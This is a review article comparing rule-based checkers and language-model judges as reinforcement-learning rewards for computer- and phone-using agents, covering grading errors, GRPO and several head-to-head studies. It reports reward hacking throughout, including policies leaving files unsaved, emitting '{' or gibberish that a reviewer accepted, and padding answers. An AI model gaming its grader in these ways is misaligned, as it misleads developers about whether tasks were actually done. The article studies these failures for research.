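# Confounds in head-to-head studies of programmatic and judged rewards for agents

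## How agents are trained with checkers and with judges, and what a fair comparison would measure

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, a browser, a phone or a computer. Developers commonly improve agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task and receives a score, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward can come from a program that checks the outcome or from a second language model that reads what the agent did and gives a verdict. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 trained the same agent both ways, and their results differ on which reward works better.

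The question matters in practice because the two rewards differ in the work they require and the tasks they can cover. Experts have to write checking rules task by task, which is slow, and the rules may not cover every way of succeeding, as Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentRewardBench*. A language model judge needs only the instruction and a record of the attempt, so it can grade tasks that have no checking program.

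### One task, two graders

An agent might be told to freeze the top row of a spreadsheet in LibreOffice Calc so that the headings stay in view while the user scrolls. It receives a screenshot, responds with a mouse click or key press, and repeats this with each new screenshot until it declares the task done or runs out of steps. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks of roughly this kind, run on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that researchers can reset to the same saved state before every attempt.

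A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with screenshots and actions in order. Researchers also call it a rollout, usually when they are counting how many attempts training uses. The model being trained is called the policy. Given the screenshots and actions so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next action. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, put trajectories at 50 to 200 steps, typically with a single reward at the end. That reward therefore has to serve as the feedback for every action in the trajectory.

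A checker is a program that decides whether the agent did the task. Here it would open the saved file, look up the setting for frozen rows, and return 1 or 0. Most of the office tasks that Xie and colleagues built use a script that compares the final file with a reference copy or inspects particular properties of it, such as frozen panes. Papers also call such rewards rule-based, execution-based or verifiable. *OS-Omni* (2026) also grades its LibreOffice tasks from saved files and document properties, and its Windows scripts force a save first when necessary. An agent that froze the row but left the document open and unsaved could pass under a script that forces a save and fail under one that only reads the disk. Both scripts would be working as intended, but their writers would have disagreed about what counts as doing the task.

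A judge is a language model that labels or scores a trajectory's success. Papers also call it a reward model or a model-based verifier. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) prints a judge's prompt in full. The judge gets the task, then the agent's actions and screenshots step by step. The prompt can also include the agent's stated reasoning and a list of interface elements. The judge must reply with 1 or 0, a confidence level and a brief reason. The screenshots are a uniform sample that always includes the first and last.

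The two graders will agree on many attempts, but they can disagree if the agent freezes the row and then closes the window without saving. The screenshots show a frozen row, but the file on disk has not changed. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same case, in which the agent types a Calc formula correctly and never saves it. The formula looks right in each frame, but the attempt fails the evaluation script.

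A judge is an evaluator in which a model reaches the verdict, whether it sees images or files. *AgentHorizon* (2026) distinguishes a direct judge, which receives one fixed representation of the attempt in a single request, from an agentic judge, which uses tools to search the record. Suh and colleagues let one of their judges run read-only commands on the live machine, so it could open the spreadsheet itself. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, by Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), makes a similar distinction between checkers and judges. It describes rewards from tools such as compilers and tests as deterministic and independent of any model, while learned evaluators depend on a model and may drift as it changes. *SCALECUA* (2026) reports a human audit of what it calls a "judge", but this is a checker by the definition used here, because it is a Python function that reads properties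 off the final desktop files and returns a deterministic reward.

### From a verdict to an update

A common training method for agents is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, a paper on mathematical reasoning. PPO, the older algorithm that inspired it, trains an extra model to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO does without that model. It compares attempts with one another, so that, in the account of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an attempt's standing depends entirely on its peers from the same prompt. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round into four steps:

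1. The current policy makes several attempts at the same task.
2. A checker or a judge gives each attempt i a reward R_i.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, A_i = (R_i − mean) / std, where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group.
4. The algorithm makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the actions in attempts with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

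Many versions add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. *WEBAGENT-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to agents that browse the web. It starts several browsers on the same page, runs the agent separately in each, and gives every action in a trajectory the same advantage.

In a hypothetical group of four rollouts of the spreadsheet task, only one succeeds. The checker grades all four correctly, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.433. The judge makes one mistake, passing the rollout that never saved, so its rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5.

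| What the agent did | Checker's reward | Advantage | Judge's reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Froze the row and saved | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |
| Froze the row, closed without saving | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| Froze the first column instead | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Ran out of steps in the menus | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |

One wrong verdict has changed all four advantages. The algorithm now encourages the unsaved attempt instead of discouraging it, and discourages the other two failures more strongly. The correct attempt's advantage falls by about two fifths, even though the judge graded it correctly. Nothing in this update favours saving over not saving. If the judge had instead rejected the one success, all four rewards would be 0 and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

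### Two kinds of wrong verdict

Both checkers and judges sometimes accept a failed trajectory (a false pass) or reject a successful one (a false fail). *WindowsWorld* (2026) compares a judge that reads screenshots with human annotators. It traces the judge's false passes to windows that hid the real state of the program, and its false fails to target states that the agent reached and then hid by minimising or switching windows. The judge and the annotators agreed well overall, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.83 on final verdicts. A checker script that looks only at a spreadsheet's frozen-row setting would pass an agent that froze the row but also deleted a column of data. If the agent saved a correct spreadsheet under a new name, a script that checks for the old name would reject it, even if the user didn't mind the change.

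Two ratios summarise these errors. Precision is the share of passed trajectories that truly succeeded. Recall is the share of true successes that the grader passed. Suppose a judge grades 100 trajectories, 40 of them real successes:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent succeeded | 36 | 4 (false fails) | 40 |
| Agent failed | 12 (false passes) | 48 | 60 |

Its precision is 36/48, or 75%, and its recall is 36/40, or 90%.

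Lù and colleagues measured precision and recall against expert labels on trajectories from web agents. The benchmarks' own rules had 83.8% precision and 55.9% recall, while a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall. For every 100 real successes, the rules passed 56 and wrongly passed about 11 failures, while the judge passed 83 and wrongly passed about 36 failures. The study tested judges from early 2025, so its results are weak evidence about current ones.

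*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of grading errors and found that the direction of the errors depends on what the grader checks and who built it. It found no general rule that programs reject too much and models accept too much. For example, one learned reward model for mathematics in the collection passed only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones.

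The judge's precision also depends on the policy. If the judge in the table still passes 90% of successes and 20% of failures, but the policy is weaker and succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, the judge passes 9 successes and 18 failures, and its precision drops from 75% to 33%. A precision figure measured on one set of trajectories may therefore not hold for the policy at the start or end of training.

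For training, the gap between those two pass rates is more useful. Rad and colleagues call it J, which is 1 minus the false-fail rate minus the false-pass rate. They show that under GRPO with pass/fail rewards, the average advantage of good attempts exceeds that of bad attempts by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The spreadsheet group matches this formula exactly. With the checker, J is 1 and σ is 0.433, so the difference in advantage is 2.31. The judge passed one failure in three, so J is 2/3, σ is 0.5, and the difference falls to 1.33. Under their model, errors slow learning but don't change its end point as long as J is above zero. Learning stops when J is zero, and the agent gets worse when J is negative. Their experiments on Python programming tasks with artificial noise showed the same change at zero. However, Gupta and Joshi note that random errors also lower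 final accuracy when the training budget is fixed, as it is in real runs.

This reasoning assumes that the judge's errors are random, but accepting the unsaved spreadsheet is not a random error. A judge that accepts closing the window without saving may well do so every time. Gupta and Joshi call such errors systematic because they depend on some property of the response, which a policy can learn to produce. GRPO reinforces whatever the grader accepts, so the policy could learn to freeze the row and close the window, earning more reward while leaving the file unchanged. Raising the reward through behaviour that does not accomplish the task is called reward hacking. Precision and recall on a fixed set of old trajectories cannot show how often a policy will find such behaviour once training rewards it.

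### What a head-to-head study tries to estimate

A head-to-head study trains copies of one starting model under different conditions, called arms. One arm learns from programmatic reward, which comes from a checker, and another from judged reward, which comes from a judge. The researchers then run the trained policies on test tasks and use a success measure to score the attempts as a percentage. The success measure can be the same as the training reward. Wei and colleagues, who trained with a checker only, used the web environment's built-in rules both to give rewards and to compute the success rate. An independent success measure is one that was not used as the reward in either arm, such as grading by people who don't know which policy made each attempt.

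What a reader wants to know is how often each policy does what the instruction intended. Call this true success, and write S(π) for the probability that a policy π truly accomplishes a task drawn from the kind of work in question. The study is then trying to estimate

Δ = average S(judge-trained policy) − average S(checker-trained policy)

when only the source of the reward changes. The starting model, the training tasks, the number of rollouts, the update rule and the form of the reward all stay the same. The averages run over repeated training runs, because two runs of the same arm with different random seeds end in different policies.

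Measuring Δ requires training both arms, because it can't be inferred from the difference in accuracy between the graders. Gupta and Joshi cite a model-based verifier for mathematics that classified answers far more accurately than a rule-based checker but improved on it by only 0.8 points as a training reward. They also cite a checklist-based judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but trained better policies.

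A confound is a difference between the arms, other than the source of the reward, that could explain the difference in their results. If a judge-trained policy scores five points higher and something else also separated the arms, the five points may belong to the something else. The rival explanations for published gaps fall into four families, counting among them a choice of tasks that favours one arm:

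- The success measure may be the reward of one arm, so that one policy has practised on the yardstick and the other has not.
- A checker arm needs tasks that have checkers, and those tasks may flatter checkers compared with the rest of the work that people give to agents.
- The arms may have unequal budgets of rollouts, updates or computing time, or rewards of different form, such as pass/fail in one and a graded or step-by-step score in the other.
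- The judge may have learned from the test tasks or from close relatives of them, so that its rewards carry knowledge of the test into one arm only.

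## The case that judged rewards can replace programmatic ones

The most ambitious claim about judged rewards is that developers can drop the checker, train on a judge alone, and get an agent at least as good. The main evidence comes from *SeekJudge*, in which Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the same agents on a benchmark's own rules and on several judges. The agents trained on the researchers' own judge did best on new tasks. A further argument, from research on text answers, is that training tolerates so much grading error that even a cheap judge is good enough.

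### What goes wrong with rules

Wan and colleagues make three criticisms of rule-based checkers. First, a rule can't list every valid result of an open-ended task, such as making a drawing. Second, rules read an application's internal state through its layout or internal interfaces, so each application needs its own parser, which stops working when a new version changes what it reads. Third, stored answers go out of date. If a task asks who runs a company and the company then appoints a new chief executive, the rule rejects agents that give the correct name.

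Wan and colleagues' own data bear mostly on the complaint about valid results. They ran a judge built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, over about 1,000 trajectories that rules had already graded. The judge and the rules disagreed on 71, or about 7%. A person rechecked those 71 without knowing which grader had given which verdict, and sided with the judge on 48. If both graders were right wherever they agreed, the rules were wrong about 5% of the time and the judge about 2%. So these rules were mostly right, and the judge that beat them was far more expensive to run than the one the team later trained with.

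Other studies disagree about how accurate rule-based checks are. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that OSWorld-Verified, a repaired release of the OSWorld benchmark, still marks successful attempts as failures, so it used human graders to get reliable labels. But in *OpenComputer* (2026), the hard-coded verifier matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a language model judge matched them on 95. The accuracy of the rules seems to depend a lot on how carefully they were written.

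A judge avoids all three problems in principle. It reads the instruction and the screen, so it can accept an unforeseen result, handle a redesigned menu, and read the new chief executive's name off the page. A judge that answered from memory would become outdated too. *Weblica* (2026) trains web agents on a GPT-4o judge because programs can't check many of the tasks, and reports 88% agreement between the judge and human evaluators.

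Judges can also give partial credit. Suppose all four attempts at the frozen-row spreadsheet task fail. A pass/fail checker gives them all zero, so the policy learns nothing. A judge that scored the attempts 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 for progress would produce advantages of +1.21, +0.77, −0.99 and −0.99, so training would favour the first two. Both of those attempts failed, so favouring them helps only if the scores track actual progress. Programmatic checkers can give partial credit too if they check a list of items, as *OpenComputer*'s does.

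### How SeekJudge reads a trajectory

Wan and colleagues argue that judges had not already replaced programmatic rewards, despite these advantages, because they were not accurate enough. To find out why, they picked 123 trajectories that a single screenshot was enough to decide, and always gave an existing judge that screenshot. As they added other screenshots from the same attempt, the judge's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) fell from 68 to 61, and its precision fell from 56% to 45%. Noise images of the same length did not cause a comparable drop. The judge misread the decisive screenshot even though it was always in the input, and its mistakes were increasingly failed attempts that it passed.

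SeekJudge therefore separates finding the decisive screenshot from reading it. Four agents share the work, all running on one model with nine billion parameters:

1. The Ground agent looks at the screenshot before each action and names what the action hit, so that a click at coordinates 128, 453 becomes a click on a particular button.
2. The Condense agent compares the screenshots before and after the action and writes a few lines on what changed. These notes and the named actions form a text timeline of the whole attempt.
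3. The Seek agent reads the timeline. If the timeline doesn't settle the matter, it picks one screenshot and asks a specific question about it.
4. The Analyze agent sees only that screenshot and that question, and answers in text. The Seek agent adds the answer to what it knows and either asks again, for up to eight rounds, or gives its judgement.

No agent looks at more than two images at once. For the unsaved spreadsheet, the Seek agent could pick the screenshot just before the window closed and ask which button the agent clicked in the "save changes?" box. If no screenshot showed whether the file was saved, asking more questions would not help.

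The judgement includes seven scores from 0 to 100, for qualities such as progress and the reliability of the evidence for success, and a label for every step, such as "milestone" or "wrong action". A small fitted model turns the scores into one number for the trajectory. In training, the reward is that number plus twice the average value of the step labels.

Wan and colleagues built the judge by running the four-agent procedure with larger models on trajectories from 10,905 tasks, then fine-tuning the smaller model on the output. On 278 trajectories they selected because they were hard to judge, the judge reached an F1 of 74.2, while a human expert working blind reached 82.2. On the web trajectories that Lù and colleagues had experts label, the judge's F1 was 76.6, compared with 67.1 for the benchmarks' rules. That lead comes entirely from the judge's higher recall, 79.2%. Its precision,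 74.2%, was lower than that of the rules, so an agent trained on SeekJudge would be rewarded for more of its successes but also for more of its failures.

### The training comparison

Wan and colleagues used three domains of OSWorld: the Chrome browser (23 training tasks and 23 separate test tasks), the presentation program Impress (24 and 23), and the operating system (12 and 12). They started from two models: UI-TARS-1.5-7B, built to operate graphical interfaces, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model. For each model and domain, they trained a separate policy on each of four rewards: OSWorld's own rules, SeekJudge, and two earlier judges, CUAJudge and OS-Themis. Every run used GRPO with eight attempts per task and lasted 75 steps. Every 15 steps, they ran the policy on the test tasks three times, and they averaged all the results.

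The table gives success rates in percent. OSWorld's rules scored every arm, so the comparison used the rule arm's own yardstick.

| Starting model | Reward | Chrome test | Impress test | OS test | Test average | Training average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Rules | 12.8 | 30.4 | 25.6 | 22.91 | 46.55 |
| | CUAJudge | 13.9 | 33.5 | 26.1 | 24.50 | 37.72 |
| | OS-Themis | 10.1 | 32.5 | 25.0 | 22.53 | 17.56 |
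| | SeekJudge | 16.2 | 38.8 | 28.9 | 27.99 | 38.86 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Rules | 14.5 | 49.3 | 26.7 | 30.15 | 56.15 |
| | CUAJudge | 14.2 | 40.6 | 20.6 | 25.11 | 45.49 |
| | OS-Themis | 11.0 | 40.9 | 25.0 | 25.63 | 42.76 |
| | SeekJudge | 20.6 | 50.1 | 24.2 | 31.63 | 48.91 |

SeekJudge beat the rules in five of the six settings. On UI-TARS it won in every setting, by an average of 5.1 points. On Qwen it led by an average of 1.5 points, almost entirely because of Chrome. The two nearly tied on Impress, and the rules won on operating-system tasks.

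The rule arm led by more than seven points on the training tasks with both models, but that lead didn't carry over to new tasks. A supporter of judges could attribute this to repetition. If each step drew eight tasks, the policy trained on each task at least 25 times, so it could have learned what one particular script rewards without learning much about presentations in general. A judge that scores progress and individual steps might teach habits that transfer better. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other explanations, and SeekJudge's reward differed from the rules in form as well as source.

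The results for the other two judges make the general claim much harder to defend. CUAJudge beat the rules in all three domains on UI-TARS but lost in all three on Qwen, where its own pass rate rose far faster than the success rate measured by the rules. OS-Themis lost to the rules in five of six settings. On Qwen, both judges led to results about five points worse than the rules did. The study supports the narrower claim that one carefully built judge, with a graded reward, can match or beat the rules on a few dozen tasks. It barely tests the complaint about software updates, because OSWorld's resets keep the software fixed.

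### Other agents trained on judges

Wan and colleagues believed their study was the first to train on a judge in place of a benchmark's native rules and compare the two. They said earlier papers compared judges with each other or with an untrained policy, or added a judge's score to the rules instead of replacing them.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the same swap in *GSAR* on AndroidWorld's phone tasks, and the judge did worse than the rules. This was even though their judge, unlike SeekJudge, had a reference screenshot of the finished task with the important elements marked. Training on 42 tasks raised success on the full benchmark from 26.7% to 30.2% with the judge and to 32.8% with the rules. The judge produced a bit more than half the improvement that the rules did, which may be good enough where no rules exist but doesn't justify replacing existing rules.

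Two further results give judges only limited support. In *PRO-CUA* (2026), judged rewards outperform a rule-based baseline that compares each action with a reference action from a successful attempt. That baseline would penalise an agent for reaching the right result by a different route, which an outcome checker would not do. *Agent World Model* (2026) trains tool-using agents with a judge alone, code alone and a combination. For the smallest agent, judge-only training beat code-only training on three of the four reported scores, but the paper ranks judge-only training last overall.

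### How much judge error training can tolerate

SeekJudge took a lot of work to build. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, suggest that much of this effort may be unnecessary. They trained language models to answer medical, legal and financial questions. Each question comes with a rubric, a list of criteria with weights, and a grading model decides whether the answer meets each one. The reward is

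r = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all positive weights)

where criteria that describe bad behaviour have negative weights. The legal and financial questions use a rescaled version that stays between 0 and 1.

Plesner and colleagues screened 52 models as graders and took 12 of them into training, which used GRPO on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Three frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, served as the reference. They measured how well each grader agreed with the reference on a fixed set of answers, and then had the reference models score the trained policies. These are some of the results for the largest policy on the hard medical questions:

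| Grader used in training | Agreement with the reference (F1) | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| No training | – | 0.16 |

Qwen3 Next 80B disagreed with the reference far more often than GPT oss 20B did, but trained an equally good policy. Even LFM2, whose verdicts were little better than guesses, improved the policy here, although it ruined the smallest policy, whose answers shrank to about one token. Grading 1,000 tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. Averaged over all three subjects, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B came within 0.01 of the best score achieved with any grader.

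In the table, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had the same F1, but training with Gemma more than doubled the policy's score, while training with Qwen halved it. Plesner and colleagues couldn't explain the collapse, and they recommended Gemma 4 26B only after seeing the training results. A developer choosing a grader in advance has only the agreement figure, and couldn't have used it to choose between these two. The runs also had no controlled repeats with different random seeds, so small differences between scores are weak evidence.

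This result shows that a cheap judge can stand in for an expensive one on tasks that had no programmatic checker to begin with. It does not directly test whether a judge can replace a checker for agents, because every arm learned from a language model. The closest programmatic comparison is an earlier experiment that some of the same researchers ran and cite. Randomly corrupting up to 20% of unit-test verdicts in coding tasks lowered the policy's performance by only about one point, but a judge's errors are usually less random.

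Rubrics also limit the effect of a judging mistake, which a single pass/fail verdict can't do. The medical, legal and financial tasks average 11 to 18 criteria each, so one wrong verdict usually changes the reward only slightly. In the unsaved spreadsheet example, one wrong verdict distorted the whole group.

Agents are harder to grade, too. A grader can read all of a text answer, but the evidence of what an agent did may be in a file that no screenshot shows. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, which shares several authors with the cheap-verifier paper, studied 2,464 criteria from investment-banking tasks. They sorted the checks these criteria require into nine kinds, six of which depend on things like spreadsheet formulas and layout data that are lost when a file is converted to text or an image. They propose a judge that works inside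 the agent's environment and opens the files itself. Running on the inexpensive Gemini 3 Flash, it matched the best existing verifier at spotting unmet criteria for a fifth of the cost. Cheap grading may therefore work for agents if the judge can access the evidence, but the study measured grading accuracy and did not train any agents with the judge.

Where researchers have trained agents on judges of different quality, the errors did matter. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, used a small model that sees only the instruction and the final screenshot. They estimated its error rates on separate tasks and corrected each reward to

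corrected reward = (verdict − false-pass rate) / J

where J is 1 minus both error rates, as before. The corrected rewards are right on average if the estimated rates are. Across benchmarks on macOS, Windows and Linux, success rose by 12.6 points on average over the untrained agent, 5.1 points more than with the raw verdicts. So a crude judge was useful, and accounting for its errors was worth a good deal more. The study used PPO, and the same correction would do nothing under GRPO, because normalising within the group cancels it. It had no arm trained on rules.

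Zhang and colleagues trained phone agents on an older judge that rarely failed a good attempt but often passed a bad one. These false passes made the rewards too optimistic during training, and the agents performed worse than those trained on the team's more accurate judge. Outside agent training, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) documents a more serious failure, in which policies trained on judges that don't reason before answering kept earning higher rewards from those judges while their scores from a stronger reference judge began to fall. Plesner and colleagues ran no dedicated test for this kind of reward hacking. On their legal and financial questions, answers grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit under every grader, and they could not tell whether the extra length was useful detail or padding that the graders happened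 to reward.

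## The case that programmatic rewards remain the better training signal

On the opposing view, developers should keep training on a checker wherever a good one exists. A judge can be right almost as often as a checker and still train a worse agent, because the policy makes thousands of attempts and learns to repeat whatever the judge wrongly accepts. The most direct evidence about agents comes from phone tasks, where a rule-based reward outperformed three judges as a training signal under matched settings. Most of the evidence on how policies exploit judges comes from single-turn tasks, where a model writes one answer and takes no actions.

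### What a checker offers

Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, argues that a program returns the same score every time at almost no cost, and that a policy can't raise its score through flattery, as it can with a learned scorer. Verma also argues that training is easier to debug when the reward is a known computation, because the developer can work out what behaviour it encourages.

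The cost advantage of programmatic rewards has limits, because someone has to write the checker and running it can be slow. When Zhang and colleagues trained phone agents, their judge took less time on most tasks than the rule-based checker, which had to query the device repeatedly. But *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on human-labelled trajectories from four platforms and found that the judges that stayed accurate on the hardest cases cost far too much to use in training.

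The claim about flattery has better support. The judges' most common error in *OSReward* was accepting an incomplete task, because they relied more on the agent's text than on the screen. Writing "the row is frozen and the file is saved" might convince such a judge, but it wouldn't affect the result of a script that opens the file and checks it.

Verma also warns that a checkable reward can still be unsafe. A program rewarded one of the handbook's search agents for word overlap with a reference answer. The agent learned to make needless tool calls, and training collapsed. A programmatic reward is hard to game only when it checks something close to what the user wants.

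### A rule against three judges on phone tasks

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* introduces MobileJudgeBench, a set of 931 phone-agent trajectories with human labels, and tests whether judges that agree with the labels also train better agents. The researchers trained UI-TARS-7B-SFT on 553 variations of 38 easy task templates from AndroidWorld. One arm got its rewards from AndroidWorld's own scripts, which inspect the phone's state. The other three got theirs from judges that shared a prompt but ran on different models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Each judge received the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots, but not its reasoning.

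The four arms shared all their training settings. Every reward was pass/fail, and training ran for up to 300 GRPO steps, each with eight rollouts on each of two tasks. Each policy then attempted all 116 AndroidWorld templates with three random seeds. AndroidWorld's scripts graded these attempts, so the rule arm was tested on the same reward it was trained on, and the paper calls that arm's result an upper bound.

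All figures are percentages:

| Reward | Agreement with human labels | Easy tasks, best checkpoint | All 116 tasks, best checkpoint | All 116 tasks, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld's rules | 94.6 | 54.6 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5-mini judge | 92.2 | 45.4 | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 judge | 88.8 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B judge | 88.8 | 39.9 | 26.4 | 25.9 |

The rule arm solved about eight more of the 116 tasks than the best judge arm. The lead is the same at the final checkpoint, so it did not come from choosing each arm's best checkpoint on the test tasks.

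The more accurate graders trained the better policies, and the two judges that tied on accuracy, GPT-5.2 and Qwen, trained policies that performed similarly. Those two judges made different mistakes. When GPT-5.2 passed an attempt, it was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 80.2% for Qwen. The policy trained with GPT-5.2 had a slightly better best checkpoint, which would fit the idea that false passes do more damage than false fails, but the two policies tied at the final checkpoint and the researchers treat the idea as only suggestive. GPT-5.2 was also a less accurate judge than GPT-5-mini, so a newer model is not necessarily a better judge.

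Accuracy is much worse at predicting the size of the gaps. The agreement figures come from 205 AndroidWorld trajectories, so the rule beat GPT-5-mini on only about five trajectories, yet the gap in success was 6.6 points. Accuracy dropped more from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2, but their best checkpoints were only 2.3 points apart. A defender of checkers would say that the judges' mistakes were consistent enough for the policy to learn them, so a few errors did a lot of harm. But the rule arm also had the advantage of being tested on its own reward, which could produce the same pattern, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

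The agreement figures may also understate the rule's accuracy. The annotators worked from screenshots, actions and the agent's stated reasoning, while the scripts could read the phone's internal state. *Agentic Reward Modeling* points out that the decisive evidence for some tasks is in the system state, and that even people struggle to judge those tasks from the screen. The annotators could therefore have been wrong in some of their 11 or so disagreements with the rule.

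The three seeds applied only to testing, and the reported computing time implies one training run per arm. Chance variation between runs could easily account for the difference between GPT-5.2 and Qwen. The rule's lead is larger and has some outside support, since the rule arm in Zhang and colleagues' study also beat the judge arm on AndroidWorld, by 2.6 points.

### How a judge's mistakes become targets

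Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, documented the process in single-turn mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using a checker that compares the final answer with a reference answer. In some arms, a language model also reviewed the answers the checker had rejected and could overrule it. These arms still used the checker, so the study does not compare a checker with a judge working alone.

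The policy averaged 57.3 across six mathematics benchmarks when trained with an off-the-shelf reviewer of 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 55.0 for the checker alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the reviewer on labelled verdicts, which raised its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 on a fixed set of answers that the checker had rejected.

The fine-tuned reviewer judged answers better but was a worse training reward. After about 450 training iterations, the policy's reward jumped, but separate grading by GPT-4o showed no matching improvement and later a steep fall. The policy had learned to answer with a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish, which the reviewer marked correct. The best checkpoint trained with the reviewer scored 55.6, barely ahead of the best one trained with the checker. On a second mathematics dataset, training with the reviewer led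 to a score of 55.5, compared with 58.7 for the checker. On general science questions, the scores were 35.9 with the reviewer and 41.4 with the checker, compared with 36.4 before training.

The off-the-shelf reviewer had a similar weakness. In a separate test it accepted 23.6% of wrong answers made of empty symbols, yet no policy exploited this during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) states that training can reinforce a trick only if the policy already produces it sometimes and the judge rewards it. Of 174,760 answers sampled from that study's starting model, only 19 belonged to any of 14 known families of tricks. A judge's serious flaw can therefore go unnoticed for a whole training run, so a run without exploitation is weak evidence that the judge is sound.

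The problem may be worse for agents than these figures suggest. Hardly any model answers a mathematics question with "{", but an untrained agent could routinely leave a file unsaved. In MobileJudgeBench, when at least four of five judging methods running on Qwen misjudged a trajectory, they had usually accepted a failed one. Most often, the agent had finished only part of the task or ignored a condition such as "nearest". These are also ordinary mistakes, which a policy makes from the first rollout without having to discover them.

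### When reward rises and success falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out why the starting share of such attempts matters. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Let p be the share of attempts that the grader accepts, and q the share of accepted attempts that are really failures. If the grader never rejects a success, which they assume, true success is p(1 − q). Training pushes p up, but true success falls whenever

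p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

Suppose a policy's acceptance rate rises from 60% to 80% while the share of false passes among accepted attempts rises from 30% to 50%. The reward has risen by a third, but the true success rate has fallen from 42% to 40%.

False passes influence each update in proportion to their share of the accepted attempts, so a larger share pushes the policy harder towards producing more of them. Moya and colleagues simulated this with bandits, simple problems in which the policy makes one choice and receives one reward. When false passes began as 10% of accepted choices, success rose throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. The reward rose in all three cases. In this model, whether a given grader harms training can depend on the policy being trained.

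They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to turn six digits into twelve by following a table of rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. At the start, more than half of the answers the grader accepted were wrong. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the share of answers accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Correctness collapsed in the same way in a run from a different starting mixture, so the experiment shows how bad the outcome can be but doesn't isolate the effect of the initial share of accepted answers that were wrong.

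The faulty grader in that experiment is a program, so the result counts against careless checkers as much as against judges. Checkers are better than judges only if they make fewer false passes. The mathematics checkers that Huang and colleagues tested met this condition. More than 99% of the answers they passed were correct, though they rejected about 14% of correct answers on average. A false fail wastes a good attempt but doesn't reward a bad one. False fails still do harm, which grew in that study as the models giving the answers became stronger and wrote correct answers in forms that the rules didn't recognise. Checkers for agents seem more prone to false passes. In Lù and colleagues' web study, about one in six of the attempts that the rules passed had failed.

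Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone can't reveal false passes, because they receive the same reward as real successes. Outside information can reveal them, and when the team used the true correctness of a random quarter of the accepted answers to adjust the updates, the policy reached 95.2% correctness on the digit task.

### Do better judges close the gap?

Supporters of judges can reply that these failures come from weak judges and will shrink as judges improve. The clearest support comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer single-turn medical and science questions, with a judge marking each answer against a rubric. The study did not include an arm trained with a programmatic checker. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on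 83% of medical criteria, and the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%.

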